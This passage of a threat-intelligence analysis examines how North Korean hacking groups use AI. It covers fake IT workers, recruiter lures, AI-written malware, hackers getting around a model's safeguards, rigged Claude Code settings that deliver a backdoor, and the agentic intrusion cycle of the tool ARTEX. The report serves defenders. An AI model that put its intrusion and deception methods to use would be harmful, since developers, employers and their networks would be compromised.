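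The attribution is clearer in a South Korean case from March 2026, when the group attacked an engineering company that makes equipment for handling liquid hydrogen and for the nuclear industry. The security company ESET found both TigerRAT and the Rook ransomware there, according to Help Net Security's *Oil shipments, drone makers, and a poisoned code library targeted* (2026). The company was a natural espionage target because its technology is relevant to North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. It is unclear whether the hackers stole any designs or received a ransom, but the combination of tools matches the pattern of espionage and extortion against a single victim that the agencies had described two years earlier.

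In February 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure warned customers in the public and legal sectors about an intrusion it attributed to Andariel. Mynavi News' *北朝鮮ハッカー「Andariel」の侵害が判明* (2026) reports that the hackers had opened documents on preventing money laundering, which WithSecure took as the clearest sign that they were there to spy. A state that launders money to get around sanctions could use such files to learn what investigators look for, which would indirectly help it raise funds.

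WithSecure based the attribution on TigerRAT, typical command patterns, and connections between servers. It also uncovered a 2025 operation against a South Korean maker of software that companies use to manage accounts, stock and orders. The group had targeted the same software in 2017 and 2024. WithSecure took the repeated attacks as a sign that the group had a lasting interest in supply chain compromise.

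WithSecure found evidence of three previously unknown remote access trojans on a server that the hackers used to prepare their attacks, and named them StarshellRAT, JelusRAT and GopherRAT. The group was also installing a genuine but flawed driver (the software that lets a computer control its hardware) and exploiting the flaw to switch off antivirus products. Less than a year before Microsoft reported Onyx Sleet's use of ARTEX, the group was still producing its own malware and working to disable its victims' defences.

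### Pearl Sleet

No comparable set of cases exists for Pearl Sleet. *Monthly news* (Ritter, 2023), a newsletter about Microsoft's security products, devotes two sentences to the group. Pearl Sleet is based in North Korea, has been active since at least 2012, and mainly targets North Korean defectors, print, broadcast and digital media, and religious organisations, particularly in East Asia. The newsletter announces a longer profile, available only to customers with access to Microsoft's security portal.

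Besides LAWRENCIUM, an earlier version of Microsoft's naming list gives the group the name DEV-0215. Microsoft used "DEV" labels for unidentified groups before it introduced "Storm". That name doesn't lead to another company's research either. The *Pearl Sleet* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists no malware for the group and cites only Ritter's newsletter.

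No public source explains how Pearl Sleet usually breaks in, what it does afterwards or whom it has successfully attacked. The one small clue is its probable use of AI coding tools, which suggests that it makes at least some of its own malware, though the quality of that malware is unknown.

Pearl Sleet's targets suggest that it is interested in people and what they say about North Korea. Defectors, journalists and churches have contacts, sources and private messages, but few have military secrets such as submarine designs. The short profile doesn't mention ransomware or theft of money, which makes Pearl Sleet look more like a surveillance group than Onyx Sleet does. But two sentences from 2023 are not enough to rule out other work, and the group may have changed since.

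Other North Korean hackers go after the same people. ESET found that a group it calls ScarCruft had compromised a gaming platform used in Yanbian, a Chinese region on the North Korean border, to gather information on refugees and defectors. ScarCruft doesn't appear in Microsoft's list under any name, and neither company has said that it is Pearl Sleet. An interest in defectors is much too common among North Korea's security services to show that the two are the same group. Using ScarCruft's operations to fill gaps in Pearl Sleet's history could therefore credit Pearl Sleet with attacks it didn't carry out.

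Pearl Sleet's place in the North Korean state is also uncertain. The ambiguous sentence in Segye Ilbo can be read as putting it under the Reconnaissance General Bureau along with Onyx Sleet, and SBS News, a South Korean broadcaster, uses almost the same wording. The American indictment and the joint advisory independently support the claim for Onyx Sleet, but no other published source supports it for Pearl Sleet. Ritter says only that Pearl Sleet is a state group based in North Korea.

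The claim is still plausible. In September 2026 the security companies Sekoia and Kudelski Security published a study of how North Korea organises its hackers, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea’s Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters*. They found that most of the groups they examined belonged to this intelligence service, which they say is now called GRIB. They also warned that North Korea has repeatedly reorganised and renamed its hacking units. A placement of Pearl Sleet that was correct a few years ago could therefore be out of date.

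## AI for false identities, recruiters and lures

North Korean hackers' first known use of AI was to deceive people. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that the North Korean group Emerald Sleet had been using language models to prepare for phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up information or access).

Emerald Sleet, better known as Kimsuky, spies on people who study North Korea. In 2023 it posed as universities and non-governmental organisations and asked experts for their views on foreign policy towards the country. The group used language models to find think tanks, government organisations and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear programme, and to draft text, probably to send to such people. It also asked the models about published software flaws, including a Windows flaw from 2022, and got help with simple scripts.

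Microsoft and OpenAI had not seen any significant attacks that relied on the models, or anything particularly new in how the hackers used them. They disabled the group's accounts. This early finding is better supported than some later ones, because Microsoft shared what it knew about the group's infrastructure and OpenAI could compare that with activity on its own platform.

Fluent writing is valuable to Emerald Sleet because sometimes it only wants an expert to reply. Greg Schlomer, who researches North Korean hackers at Microsoft, said on a Microsoft podcast in March 2026 that the group had used much the same methods for nearly a decade. It sends malware or, more recently, just draws out information in ordinary conversation. Schlomer said AI removes the spelling and punctuation mistakes that people have learned to look for in phishing emails. He added that a model could copy a public figure's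 style from old blog posts, but did not say that Emerald Sleet had done this.

### The fake remote workers

Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for the North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. There are thousands of them, mostly in North Korea, China and Russia. Microsoft's June 2025 profile, *Jasper Sleet*, reports that the company had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that these workers had created. There were probably fewer workers than accounts, since a worker with several false identities needs several addresses.

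Microsoft learned much about the workers' use of AI from an online repository they had carelessly left public. The repository, which Microsoft found in October 2024, contained the workers' CVs, photos of them before and after editing with AI, guides to identity theft and to bidding for freelance work, and a sheet tracking their work and the payments they had received.

The workers start by choosing a job. Microsoft described in March 2026 how they give an AI system advertisements for software and IT jobs and ask it to summarise the skills each employer wants. They then invent an applicant with those skills. They often apply through staffing companies, which Microsoft considers the easiest way in, or look for work on freelance sites.

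Next, the workers steal an identity that fits the country of the job, or rent one from someone who knows how it will be used. AI can suggest names that suit a nationality (Microsoft's example is a request for 100 Greek names), propose email addresses, and write a CV and cover letter. The workers also set up LinkedIn profiles and fill GitHub pages with supposed samples of their earlier work.

Schlomer said that the time needed to create believable identities used to limit the scheme, but AI has removed this limit. AI also makes suspending accounts less effective, because a worker who loses one fake applicant can quickly create another. AI companies can't easily stop this with safeguards, because asking for help with a CV is a normal request and the workers don't have to trick the model into answering.

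The workers use an AI program called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their CVs. They sometimes use one portrait for several invented people, changing the background or other small details, so an employer who compares applications could notice.

The workers began using AI to alter their voices and video later. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that they were experimenting with voice-changing software, but it had not seen them combine an AI voice with AI video. By March 2026 it had seen them disguise their accents in interviews. According to OKDIARIO, the October 2026 survey includes altered video and backgrounds as well as photos and voices. It isn't known how often a worker has got through a live interview using a synthetic face.

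The workers practise for interviews with scripts that include a reason they have to work remotely. They use AI to prepare answers and solve programming tests, and IntelFusions has reported on North Korean hires who used ChatGPT to pass. The older methods were to pay an accomplice to appear in the worker's place or to claim that the camera was broken. Microsoft therefore advises employers to see a candidate on camera in several calls.

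That advice becomes less useful as fake video improves. Biometric Update's *Microsoft picks Reality Defender, Resemble AI as deepfake detection partners for Teams* (2026) reports that Microsoft now has four outside partners for detecting synthetic media in its Teams video calls. One partner's tool checks short samples of a call for signs of AI and privately shows the result to the organiser. It could expose a synthetic face, but not an accomplice who appears in the interview with their own face.

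Once the worker is hired, the employer sends a laptop to an accomplice in the country where the worker claims to live. The accomplice often runs a "laptop farm", a place where many such computers stay switched on and connected, and installs software that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad. The worker then uses AI to translate messages, draft replies to colleagues, answer technical questions and write pieces of code. Workers with several jobs also use it to keep each invented person's tone consistent.

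It is unclear how much the workers need this help. Microsoft calls them highly skilled, and some employers described them as among their most talented staff. But Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel told Wired, according to Infobae, that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad have strong technical skills, and that AI lets the weaker ones run successful campaigns. Both accounts could be true, since there are thousands of workers, and AI would then matter most for those who could not previously have kept a programming job.

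AI does less to hide where these workers are. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes how Microsoft found them inside its customers' networks. A single device was approving logins for several supposed employees of the same company. Some accounts first logged in from American or other Western addresses and later from Russia, China or elsewhere in Asia, often through a service that hides a user's location. Using AI to write better would not hide either clue. Microsoft says that it protected more than 40 organisations and that the workers had spread from IT companies to retail, health care, finance, manufacturing and energy.

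The last step is sending the wages to North Korea. The employer pays into a bank account that an accomplice has opened or lent, and the accomplice transfers and launders the money. Microsoft's profile describes no use of AI at this step. American prosecutors said in January 2025 that two North Koreans and three accomplices had earned at least $866,255 from ten of the 64 or more companies they had infiltrated since 2018. Christina Marie Chapman, an American who ran a laptop farm, helped workers get jobs at 309 companies using the identities of 68 Americans. HeadTopics reports that the fraud brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea, or about $55,000 per company, and that Chapman was sentenced to 102 months in prison.

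AI has made fake job applicants much easier to create, but a worker who gets hired still usually needs an accomplice abroad to receive a laptop and provide a bank account. Police can arrest these accomplices, who are harder to replace than a CV.

### Fake recruiters

From 8 to 12 June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for a company that supposedly used AI to analyse blockchains, the public records of cryptocurrency transactions. It contacted people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment with offers of software engineering jobs. The company had its own web domains and social media profiles, and its recruiters knew the industry. During the same five days, Jade Sleet ran similar campaigns through two other front companies with comparable infrastructure.

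A recruiter can ask for things that would seem suspicious from a stranger. Expel described a North Korean group that offered programmers jobs and then sent them an infected file as a technical test. Accounts of Jade Sleet's June campaign don't say what the recruiters sent or whether they deceived anyone.

Microsoft took the speed and breadth of the campaign as a sign that the group was using generative AI to study its targets and contact more of them. That is plausible, because a language model can quickly write profiles, company websites and messages that refer to a person's job. But the five days cover only the campaigns themselves, and the preparation may have taken much longer. The group could have spent the spring building three companies and then used them all in one week, or given each company to a different small team. The dates when the group registered the domains and created the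 profiles would help settle this, but the press accounts don't include them.

Jade Sleet and Diamond Sleet both invent companies. IntelFusions notes that Diamond Sleet's were telecommunications companies with invented staff. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google had seen a suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, use AI to help deceive people at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Because Google has its own data, this separately supports the general pattern, but it doesn't confirm Microsoft's reading of the June campaign.

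### Onyx Sleet's PDF lures

In August and September 2026, Onyx Sleet used AI to create more than 100 PDFs, each containing details about its target, for mass phishing of South Korean users. This is the best-documented example of AI use by either ARTEX user.

A PDF usually carries metadata, such as when the file was created and with what program. The metadata of these PDFs showed that Onyx Sleet had produced dozens at a time within minutes. VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* reports that Microsoft judged from this speed and volume that the group had very probably used an AI platform.

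The metadata is good evidence of automation, since a person couldn't type dozens of tailored documents in a few minutes, but automation doesn't require AI. Offices have long used mail merge, which fills the gaps in a letter from a list of names, employers and job titles. A short script can do the same and save dozens of letters as PDFs in less than a minute.

The creation time may also show only when the hackers saved a file as a PDF. They could have written the texts by hand over several days and then converted them all at once. The total number is also weak evidence of automation, because 100 documents in two months is fewer than two a day, which one person could write by hand.

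Other features of the files would distinguish a template from a language model better than the number made per minute.

| Feature | Filled-in template | Language model | Reported about the PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between files | Often a fraction of a second | Usually several seconds, and uneven | Dozens within minutes, without exact intervals |
| Wording | The same around the gaps | Can differ throughout | Nothing |
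| Details about the target | Entries from a list, such as a name or employer | Can also discuss the person's work or recent events | Specific to the target, without examples |

Microsoft has the files and may have checked all of this. In other cases it has cited evidence of AI use beyond speed, such as emojis and chatty comments in Coral Sleet's malware. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft also found several signs of AI in a fraud campaign of more than a million emails in August 2026.

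Microsoft said AI had helped the criminals in that fraud campaign improve their templates and tailor emails to the recipients. Onyx Sleet may have combined the two methods in a similar way. It could have asked a model to write one convincing document and then used a script to make a copy for each target. In that case, Microsoft would be right that the group used AI, but AI would have done much less of the work than "100 AI-generated lures" suggests.

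AI probably played some part, since by August 2026 chatbots were an easy way to write such documents and several other North Korean groups were using them. But the published evidence of automation is much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the documents. Onyx Sleet also has less to gain from a model's fluency than a group that writes in English, because its hackers and their targets both speak Korean. A model could still help the hackers replace North Korean expressions with South Korean ones.

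It makes little difference to network defenders which method the group used. Security products can block a known malicious file by its fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single word changes the fingerprint. A script that inserts a different name in each PDF defeats this check just as well as a model that rewrites the whole page. Filters must then look for features the files share, such as a link to the same server.

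### Emerald Sleet since 2024

Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) reports that the South Korean security company Genians found evidence in August that Emerald Sleet had moved some of its AI work onto its own computers. The group had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running and managing language models locally. It had also set up retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers.

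Genians thought the tools could help the group automate attacks, write more convincing phishing messages and analyse stolen material. Analysing stolen material would suit Emerald Sleet well. For example, if it had copied an expert's mailbox, it could ask the model whom the expert had been advising and then write to that person about the same subject.

Running a model locally also gets around the defence that OpenAI and Microsoft used in 2024, because the group doesn't need an account that a provider could close, and no provider sees its questions. Microsoft may therefore see less of what the group does. This may partly explain why Microsoft's October survey rated Emerald Sleet's adoption of AI below that of the other seven groups, even though it was the first one whose AI use Microsoft had reported. Or Emerald Sleet may actually use AI for fewer tasks.

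The survey mentioned possible synthetic voice and video in Emerald Sleet's operations. Microsoft could not measure their effect, but thought it very likely that several North Korean groups saw such material as useful for deception. Emerald Sleet has spent years posing as academics in emails, so convincing fake phone calls would be of obvious use to it.

Some North Korean deceptions don't need AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea-linked hackers suspected of targeting National Assembly seminar attendee* describes an attack in which someone posing as a senior aide to a South Korean lawmaker emailed a person who had attended a seminar in September. The email asked for a completed payment form, but the attacker deliberately didn't attach one. When the recipient pointed this out, the attacker claimed to be resending the form and sent a compressed file containing malware. People are less suspicious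 of a file they have asked for. Genians attributed the attack to Kimsuky with only medium confidence, because another group could have copied the method.

### Why some groups adopted AI sooner

On the March 2026 podcast, Schlomer said Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet were the earliest adopters of AI among the groups Microsoft was watching. Schlomer explained that Jasper Sleet has thousands of operators in loosely run cells, each with its own tools and tactics, so members are free to try a new chatbot when they hear of one. Schlomer contrasted them with Jade Sleet and Citrine Sleet, which are more bureaucratic and focused on intelligence, and probably could not just start experimenting with AI.

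Another Microsoft analyst on the podcast, Vlad H., has tracked Coral Sleet for about three years. He said the group works like a startup, trying new forms of attack, dropping those that fail and expanding those that work. He also wondered whether experienced malware authors might resist AI out of pride in skills that took them years to learn, as some engineers do elsewhere.

These explanations are sensible, but the analysts inferred them from the outside, and Schlomer said the research was at an early stage. Seven months later, Microsoft's survey put Jade Sleet in the top stage alongside Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. Jade Sleet's campaign with three front companies came only three months after the podcast. If bureaucracy slowed the group down, it didn't do so for long. Jade Sleet may also have been using AI already in March without Microsoft noticing. Citrine Sleet, the other group Schlomer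 called bureaucratic, isn't among the eight in the survey, so its progress can't be compared.

The groups' work may explain the order better than their management does. Schlomer also thought that early adoption reflected the groups' tasks. All three groups in the top stage specialise in deceiving people, which chatbots could already help with, and Jade Sleet could use that help however strictly it was managed. Emerald Sleet fits this explanation less well, because its work also relies on deceiving people but it has the lowest rating.

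Schlomer expected AI to narrow the gap between North Korea's less capable and more capable groups. In November 2026, according to VOA, the South Korean security research institute INSS warned that AI could let a few North Korean hackers carry out attacks that used to take many skilled ones. INSS put North Korea's cyber workforce at about 8,400 people in August 2024. It had not found a case in which North Koreans used AI to run a whole operation autonomously, from the break-in to the theft and the handling of the money.

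Much of Onyx Sleet's work involves breaking into servers, and chatbots that write CVs would not have helped much with that. ARTEX is more relevant to that work, and Microsoft saw the group using it about three months after its release. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft takes this quick uptake as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear. Two groups and one program are limited evidence for that forecast, but they suggest that being part of a military intelligence service didn't delay Onyx Sleet's adoption of ARTEX for long.

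## AI for writing malware and corrupting software that others use

Before ARTEX, North Korean hackers' technical use of AI was mostly to write code. OKDIARIO reports that Microsoft believed Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Pearl Sleet and Sapphire Sleet had probably used coding tools such as Cursor to write, debug and rewrite malware. Onyx Sleet isn't on that list, which may only mean that Microsoft had found no sign of the group using such tools.

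Many of the victims are software developers. A developer's computer can hold cryptocurrency, passwords to a company's systems, and credentials for publishing code that other people run. Hackers who steal those publishing credentials can add malware to a program once, and its users then install the malware along with it.

The practice goes beyond the eight groups in Microsoft's survey. In January 2026 the security company Check Point reported that Konni, which Microsoft calls Opal Sleet, was attacking blockchain developers with an AI-generated backdoor (a hidden way into a computer). Konni is mainly known for attacks on South Koreans, but this phishing campaign reached Japan, Australia and India, according to The Hacker News' *Konni Hackers Deploy AI-Generated PowerShell Backdoor Against Blockchain Developers* (2026).

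### Coral Sleet's websites, servers and malware

By March 2026, Coral Sleet was using AI in most of its preparations for an attack. Microsoft saw the group use AI agents to build websites for fake companies, set up remote servers, and test and deploy malware. The group also used development platforms to create and manage both trustworthy-looking sites and the servers that send commands to infected machines. If a defender blocks one of these sites, the group can quickly replace it.

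Coral Sleet also used AI coding tools to write, improve and rewrite parts of its malware, sometimes getting around a model's safeguards to do so. Microsoft stressed that people still decided what the malware was for and when to use it.

The published evidence is clearest for OtterCookie, malware that steals passwords and lets its operator run commands on a victim's computer. Coral Sleet's version contained emojis and conversational comments, which Microsoft took as signs of AI. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) explains that people who write malware by hand rarely leave comments, and typing an emoji on a desktop computer is slow enough to interrupt their work. Hutchins calls these marks well-known signs of AI, but not conclusive proof. Microsoft also looks for long, redundant names, unnecessary layers of code and inconsistent naming, though inexperienced programmers produce all of these without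 AI.

Since April 2026, Coral Sleet has also been infecting private GitHub repositories, which store code that only invited developers can open. Microsoft thinks the group almost certainly designed the method with an AI coding tool. It is less confident about the four groups' malware in general, for which it uses the word "probably". Press accounts don't include Microsoft's reasons for this judgment or the number of repositories infected.

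An intruder usually needs access to a developer's account or computer to change a private repository, so the method probably helps Coral Sleet spread after a break-in. Colleagues tend to trust code from their own project. AI may have written the program that spreads the infection without helping the group break in.

### HexagonalRodent's job tests

The most detailed public case comes from the security company Expel, which in April 2026 described a group it calls HexagonalRodent. Hutchins, who wrote the report, attributes the group to the North Korean state with high confidence and suspects that its members may have started as fake remote workers. HexagonalRodent also uses OtterCookie, so it could include some of the same people as Coral Sleet. Hutchins gave it a new name because outsiders can't see the private evidence behind the names other companies give to hacking groups.

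The hackers offered well-paid jobs to cryptocurrency and blockchain developers. They contacted some on LinkedIn and advertised to others on career sites. They then asked applicants to do a programming test at home, such as fixing a project or adding a feature. Real employers set such tests too, so the request alone was not suspicious.

The project contained malware. The hackers had changed its settings so that just opening the folder in a popular code editor could start the infection. They also hid a second backdoor in the code to target applicants who used another editor or had switched off automatic tasks.

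For some applicants, the hackers created a company. They built a website, made LinkedIn profiles for invented executives, and in one case registered a business in Mexico. They generated many of the executives' portraits with AI and stole others from social media.

Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026) matches the group's AI tools to their uses.

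| Tool | What the hackers used it for | What its maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Writing loaders, small programs that start the main malware | Blocked the accounts and internet addresses |
| ChatGPT | Running servers, fixing code, recovering passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | Reported limited use by a few accounts, and said its models refused or redirected openly malicious requests |
| Anima | Building fake company websites | Helped Expel investigate |

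The evidence for Anima is a little weaker than it appears in the table. Hutchins could not confirm that the Anima-built site he examined belonged to HexagonalRodent, although the supposed company behind it was distributing the same malware.

Expel described heavy use of generative AI, while OpenAI saw only limited use of ChatGPT. Both can be right, because the hackers may have done most of their coding in Cursor, which can connect to models from several companies.

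Hutchins had much better evidence than emojis that AI had written two new tools. The hackers had accidentally exposed some of the instructions they gave an AI model, which confirmed it. One tool was a control panel for a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. But the group was still developing both tools, so they probably don't explain its earlier success.

That success depended on OtterCookie and a similar program, BeaverTail, which had both existed for some time. HexagonalRodent scrambled their code with a commercial product, which removed the comments and structure that could have shown whether AI wrote it. But Hutchins found signs of AI in an earlier version of the loader.

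Some applicants also used AI to check the test project before they ran it, and the most advanced models often found the backdoor easily. Several applicants then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Some of the hackers later had American AI models check the hackers' own test projects for malware, probably to find out what an applicant's model would detect.

### The $12 million in wallets

Expel got its figures from a database that the hackers had mistakenly left open. It belonged to a website that seems to have tracked each member's results for team leaders. The database listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' infected machines. Expel put the wallets' value at up to $12 million for the first three months of 2026.

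The data also contained six team numbers and 31 campaign codes. If each code stands for one person, which Hutchins could not confirm, each hacker infected about 88 machines on average.

The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* describes the $12 million as stolen, but Expel could not confirm that. The tracker listed public keys, which identify wallets and let anyone look up their balances, but not the private keys needed to move the money. The malware may have stolen private keys for some wallets, but hardware devices protected many others, and a hacker who controlled the owner's computer probably still couldn't have emptied those.

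Hutchins tried to trace the money but found it essentially impossible because the wallets held thousands of different tokens on many blockchains. He confirmed that money from at least 13 of the wallets had reached an address that North Koreans were known to control. That address had received more than $1.1 million since 2023, including about $500,000 in a single month, but some of it may have come from other operations. The $12 million is therefore the most that the listed wallets held, and the amount stolen could be far smaller.

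The infections could also lead to attacks on other people. On 18 March 2026 it emerged that someone had put malware into fast-draft, an add-on for code editors. The malware connected to a server that Expel had already linked to HexagonalRodent. Nine days earlier, OtterCookie had infected the computer of a person with the same full name as the add-on's developer. Hutchins had not seen the group corrupt shared software before and thought the hackers might simply have found a useful password among those they had stolen.

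### Whether AI made the campaign work

Hutchins had previously argued that AI would do little to help unskilled people write malware. A language model learns from published text, so it is best at reproducing well-documented techniques, which security products are also best at detecting. A skilled programmer could steer the model away from them, but a beginner wouldn't know which ones to avoid.

The HexagonalRodent case partly changed his mind. The group attacks individuals, and most personal computers lack the security software companies use, so its malware did not have to be hard to detect. He therefore thinks AI lets less skilled operators run effective campaigns. The number of infected machines supports his view that the campaign worked, though much of its success was also due to a tempting job offer and older malware.

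A few applicants opened the test on a work computer. Expel was surprised that even leading security products raised alerts only after their makers had added rules for the hackers' servers. Hutchins thinks this was luck. The malware used the programming tools NodeJS and Python, which are unusual in malware but normal on a developer's machine, so it looked like the victim's own work.

Onyx Sleet's usual targets include defence companies, which can afford such products and staff to monitor them. HexagonalRodent's luck depended on its victims being developers, so a group that used the same approach against defence companies could not count on it.

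### Sapphire Sleet and the Rust packages

OKDIARIO reports that Microsoft blamed Sapphire Sleet for an August 2026 attack on developers who use the programming language Rust. Press accounts of the survey don't name the software involved, but it was presumably arrayref, a package of ready-made code that many Rust programs include, which was attacked on 20 August.

Someone published a corrupted version of arrayref that depended on a second package, proc-macro1. That package downloaded malware, according to *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026). Someone, presumably the attacker, had also withdrawn the most recent clean versions of arrayref, which would have steered new users to the corrupted one. The Rust security team thought the attacker had probably taken over the author's computer or login details.

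*Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* (McCarthy and Read, 2026) explains that the download started while the computer was building the program from its source code, so a developer could be infected without running the finished program. The cloud security company Wiz, where McCarthy and Read work, found some version of arrayref in more than 35% of all the environments it checked and in three quarters of those with Rust. These figures measure how far the attack could have spread, not how many computers it infected.

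The Rust team received a report about proc-macro1 at 7:15 UTC, the same minute the corrupted arrayref appeared. About 20 minutes later, the attacker published corrupted versions of two more packages by the same author. The team removed all three packages after they had been online for 86 to 107 minutes. The team responded quickly, but many companies build their software automatically throughout the day, so some could still have downloaded a corrupted version.

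McCarthy and Read found that the attacker's servers overlapped with those used in recent North Korean attacks on two other software packages, axios and Mastra. *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers also linked the backdoor to earlier North Korean operations. This evidence from outside Microsoft gives good support for a North Korean origin.

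The evidence that the hackers used AI is much weaker. Microsoft thought Sapphire Sleet had probably used it, and described the malware as a notable improvement on the group's other campaigns. AI could explain the improvement, but so could a better programmer or more time. Even if the hackers used AI for the malware, they still needed the author's account to reach so many developers.

A later campaign shows one way to get such an account. In September, attackers invited members of the Rust team and owners of popular packages to fake video calls, then tried to get them to install what was supposedly an audio codec, a program that processes sound. *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the techniques match those of North Korean hackers, but that it is unclear whether the campaign is connected to the earlier attacks on Rust.

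### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the developers' AI assistants

In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers had used victims' own coding assistants to deliver malware. Google attributed the attacks to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the suspected North Korean group that had targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* gives UNC1069 as another name for the group, and Microsoft lists UNC1069 as an alias of Sapphire Sleet. The same hackers may therefore be responsible for the Rust attack and Google's cases.

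Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* describes attacks that began with fake recruiters whose profiles had AI-generated pictures. The recruiters sent people to fake meeting websites that asked them to run a script, which could give the hackers access to their computers.

From there the hackers got into the company's private code repositories and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI assistant for programmers. When a developer started the assistant, the new settings could make the computer download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The hackers also created GitHub access tokens, which work like passwords, and named them after Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google as saying that this helped hide their movement through the network. An administrator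 might well mistake such a token for part of an approved AI tool.

The hackers used the project's settings to start the download, so they didn't have to persuade Claude to do anything harmful, and a model that refuses every malicious request would not have prevented it. HexagonalRodent had used much the same trick with an ordinary code editor, so the method doesn't depend on AI. It works wherever a project's settings can start a program and developers check those settings less carefully than the code.

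Reddy mentions multiple intrusions, but the press accounts give no number of infected developers or sum of money. The hackers used AI to help create the recruiters and then used the assistant as a place to hide their malware, but neither use amounts to an AI agent breaking into a company.

### Emerald Sleet's own models

In August 2026, Genians discovered that Emerald Sleet, also known as Kimsuky, was running language models on its own computers. Infobae reports that Genians saw this as a sign that the group was moving from using AI to write deceptive messages to using it to prepare attack tools.

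In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, cyberwarrior76 describes a reconstructed query that suggests what the group wanted from the models. It asked an AI system to search a collection of documents for Gmail login details, other passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives anyone who has it control of a wallet. Such a search would be useful after a theft, when a hacker has thousands of files and needs the few that lead to money or another account.

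Searching for passwords and recovery phrases doesn't require a very capable model. A simple program can look for the word "password", but a model can also recognise a recovery phrase in an email or note that never uses that word.

cyberwarrior76 calls the move offline an adaptation and not a breakthrough, which seems right, because the work itself was familiar. Having the software also isn't the same as having a working attack tool, and the press accounts of Genians' findings don't describe an intrusion in which a local model chose the steps.

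### Agents before ARTEX

Coral Sleet's agents, the clearest North Korean example from before ARTEX, worked on the group's own websites, servers and malware, where mistakes had minor consequences. If an agent set up a server incorrectly, the hackers could delete the server and try again. Inside a victim's network, one wrong command can set off an alarm or crash a machine and end the operation.

Onyx Sleet had also tried to automate part of its technical work. In May 2026 Google reported that the group, also known as APT45, had sent an AI system thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse security flaws. The group probably used a script to send so many. Zee News' *North Korean hackers using AI to find cybersecurity blind spots* describes the analysis as recursive, which suggests that the group used the results of one round in the next.

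This work suited a group that had long relied on published flaws to get into servers. It also shows that Onyx Sleet was interested in automating such work at least two months before ARTEX came out. The finding comes from Google, so it doesn't depend on Microsoft's data. But analysing a flaw is only one step towards using it against a real server, and Zee News mentions no working exploit or victim from the group's prompts.

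Google saw attackers in general shifting towards agentic workflows in 2026. It also described PROMPTSPY, malware that uses an AI model to interpret the state of an infected machine and generate commands for it. Google's summary doesn't connect PROMPTSPY with North Korea.

As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen early experiments with AI agents, but hackers were not using them at scale. Most malicious users of AI still used it to produce text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided when to attack. Microsoft thought agents remained rare mainly because they were unreliable and carried operational risks.

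Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November hackers had begun to let agents carry out whole stages of real intrusions. Google had also found, for the first time, a system that both looked for flaws in web applications and attacked them without human involvement. The system was called exploit_agent, and its settings contained comments in Russian. Google's other examples involved criminals and suspected Chinese spies. By then, according to Microsoft, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet had started using ARTEX.

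## How ARTEX runs an intrusion, and which steps it could take over

A person starts an ARTEX intrusion by giving the program a target and a goal. AI agents then plan a step, carry it out, record the result and plan the next one. Microsoft described this cycle in its report of 25 November, which @IT summarises in the most detail. Any account of what ARTEX could do for Onyx Sleet or Pearl Sleet is an inference from the program's design and from other groups' attacks.

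### The working cycle

1. The operator sets the scope, meaning the systems to attack, and a goal.
2. A language model splits the goal into objectives that the program can check. "Get into the company" is too vague, but "log in to this server as an administrator" either works or doesn't.
3. A planner agent looks at what the program already knows and issues a short task, which ARTEX calls an "intent".
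4. A worker agent carries out the task with ordinary hacking tools and adds what it finds to a shared record.
5. The new entry prompts the planner to decide again. The planning and the work repeat until the agents reach the objective or a limit.
6. A reporter agent writes up the result, with a working demonstration of each weakness and the steps needed to repeat it.

The shared record is the database that could later give investigators evidence. It links each weakness to the system it affects, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so without such a record it would lose earlier findings during a long attack. The record should also let one agent use a password that another found an hour earlier on a different server.

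The planner keeps an ordered to-do list and starts each task only after the steps before it have succeeded. Workers on separate routes can run at the same time, and when one gains access, ARTEX immediately sends more agents to the next stage. The agents also correct their own errors. Fu (2026), in *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse*, describes a case from Google in which a system rejected a script as too large, and ARTEX shortened it and tried again within seconds.

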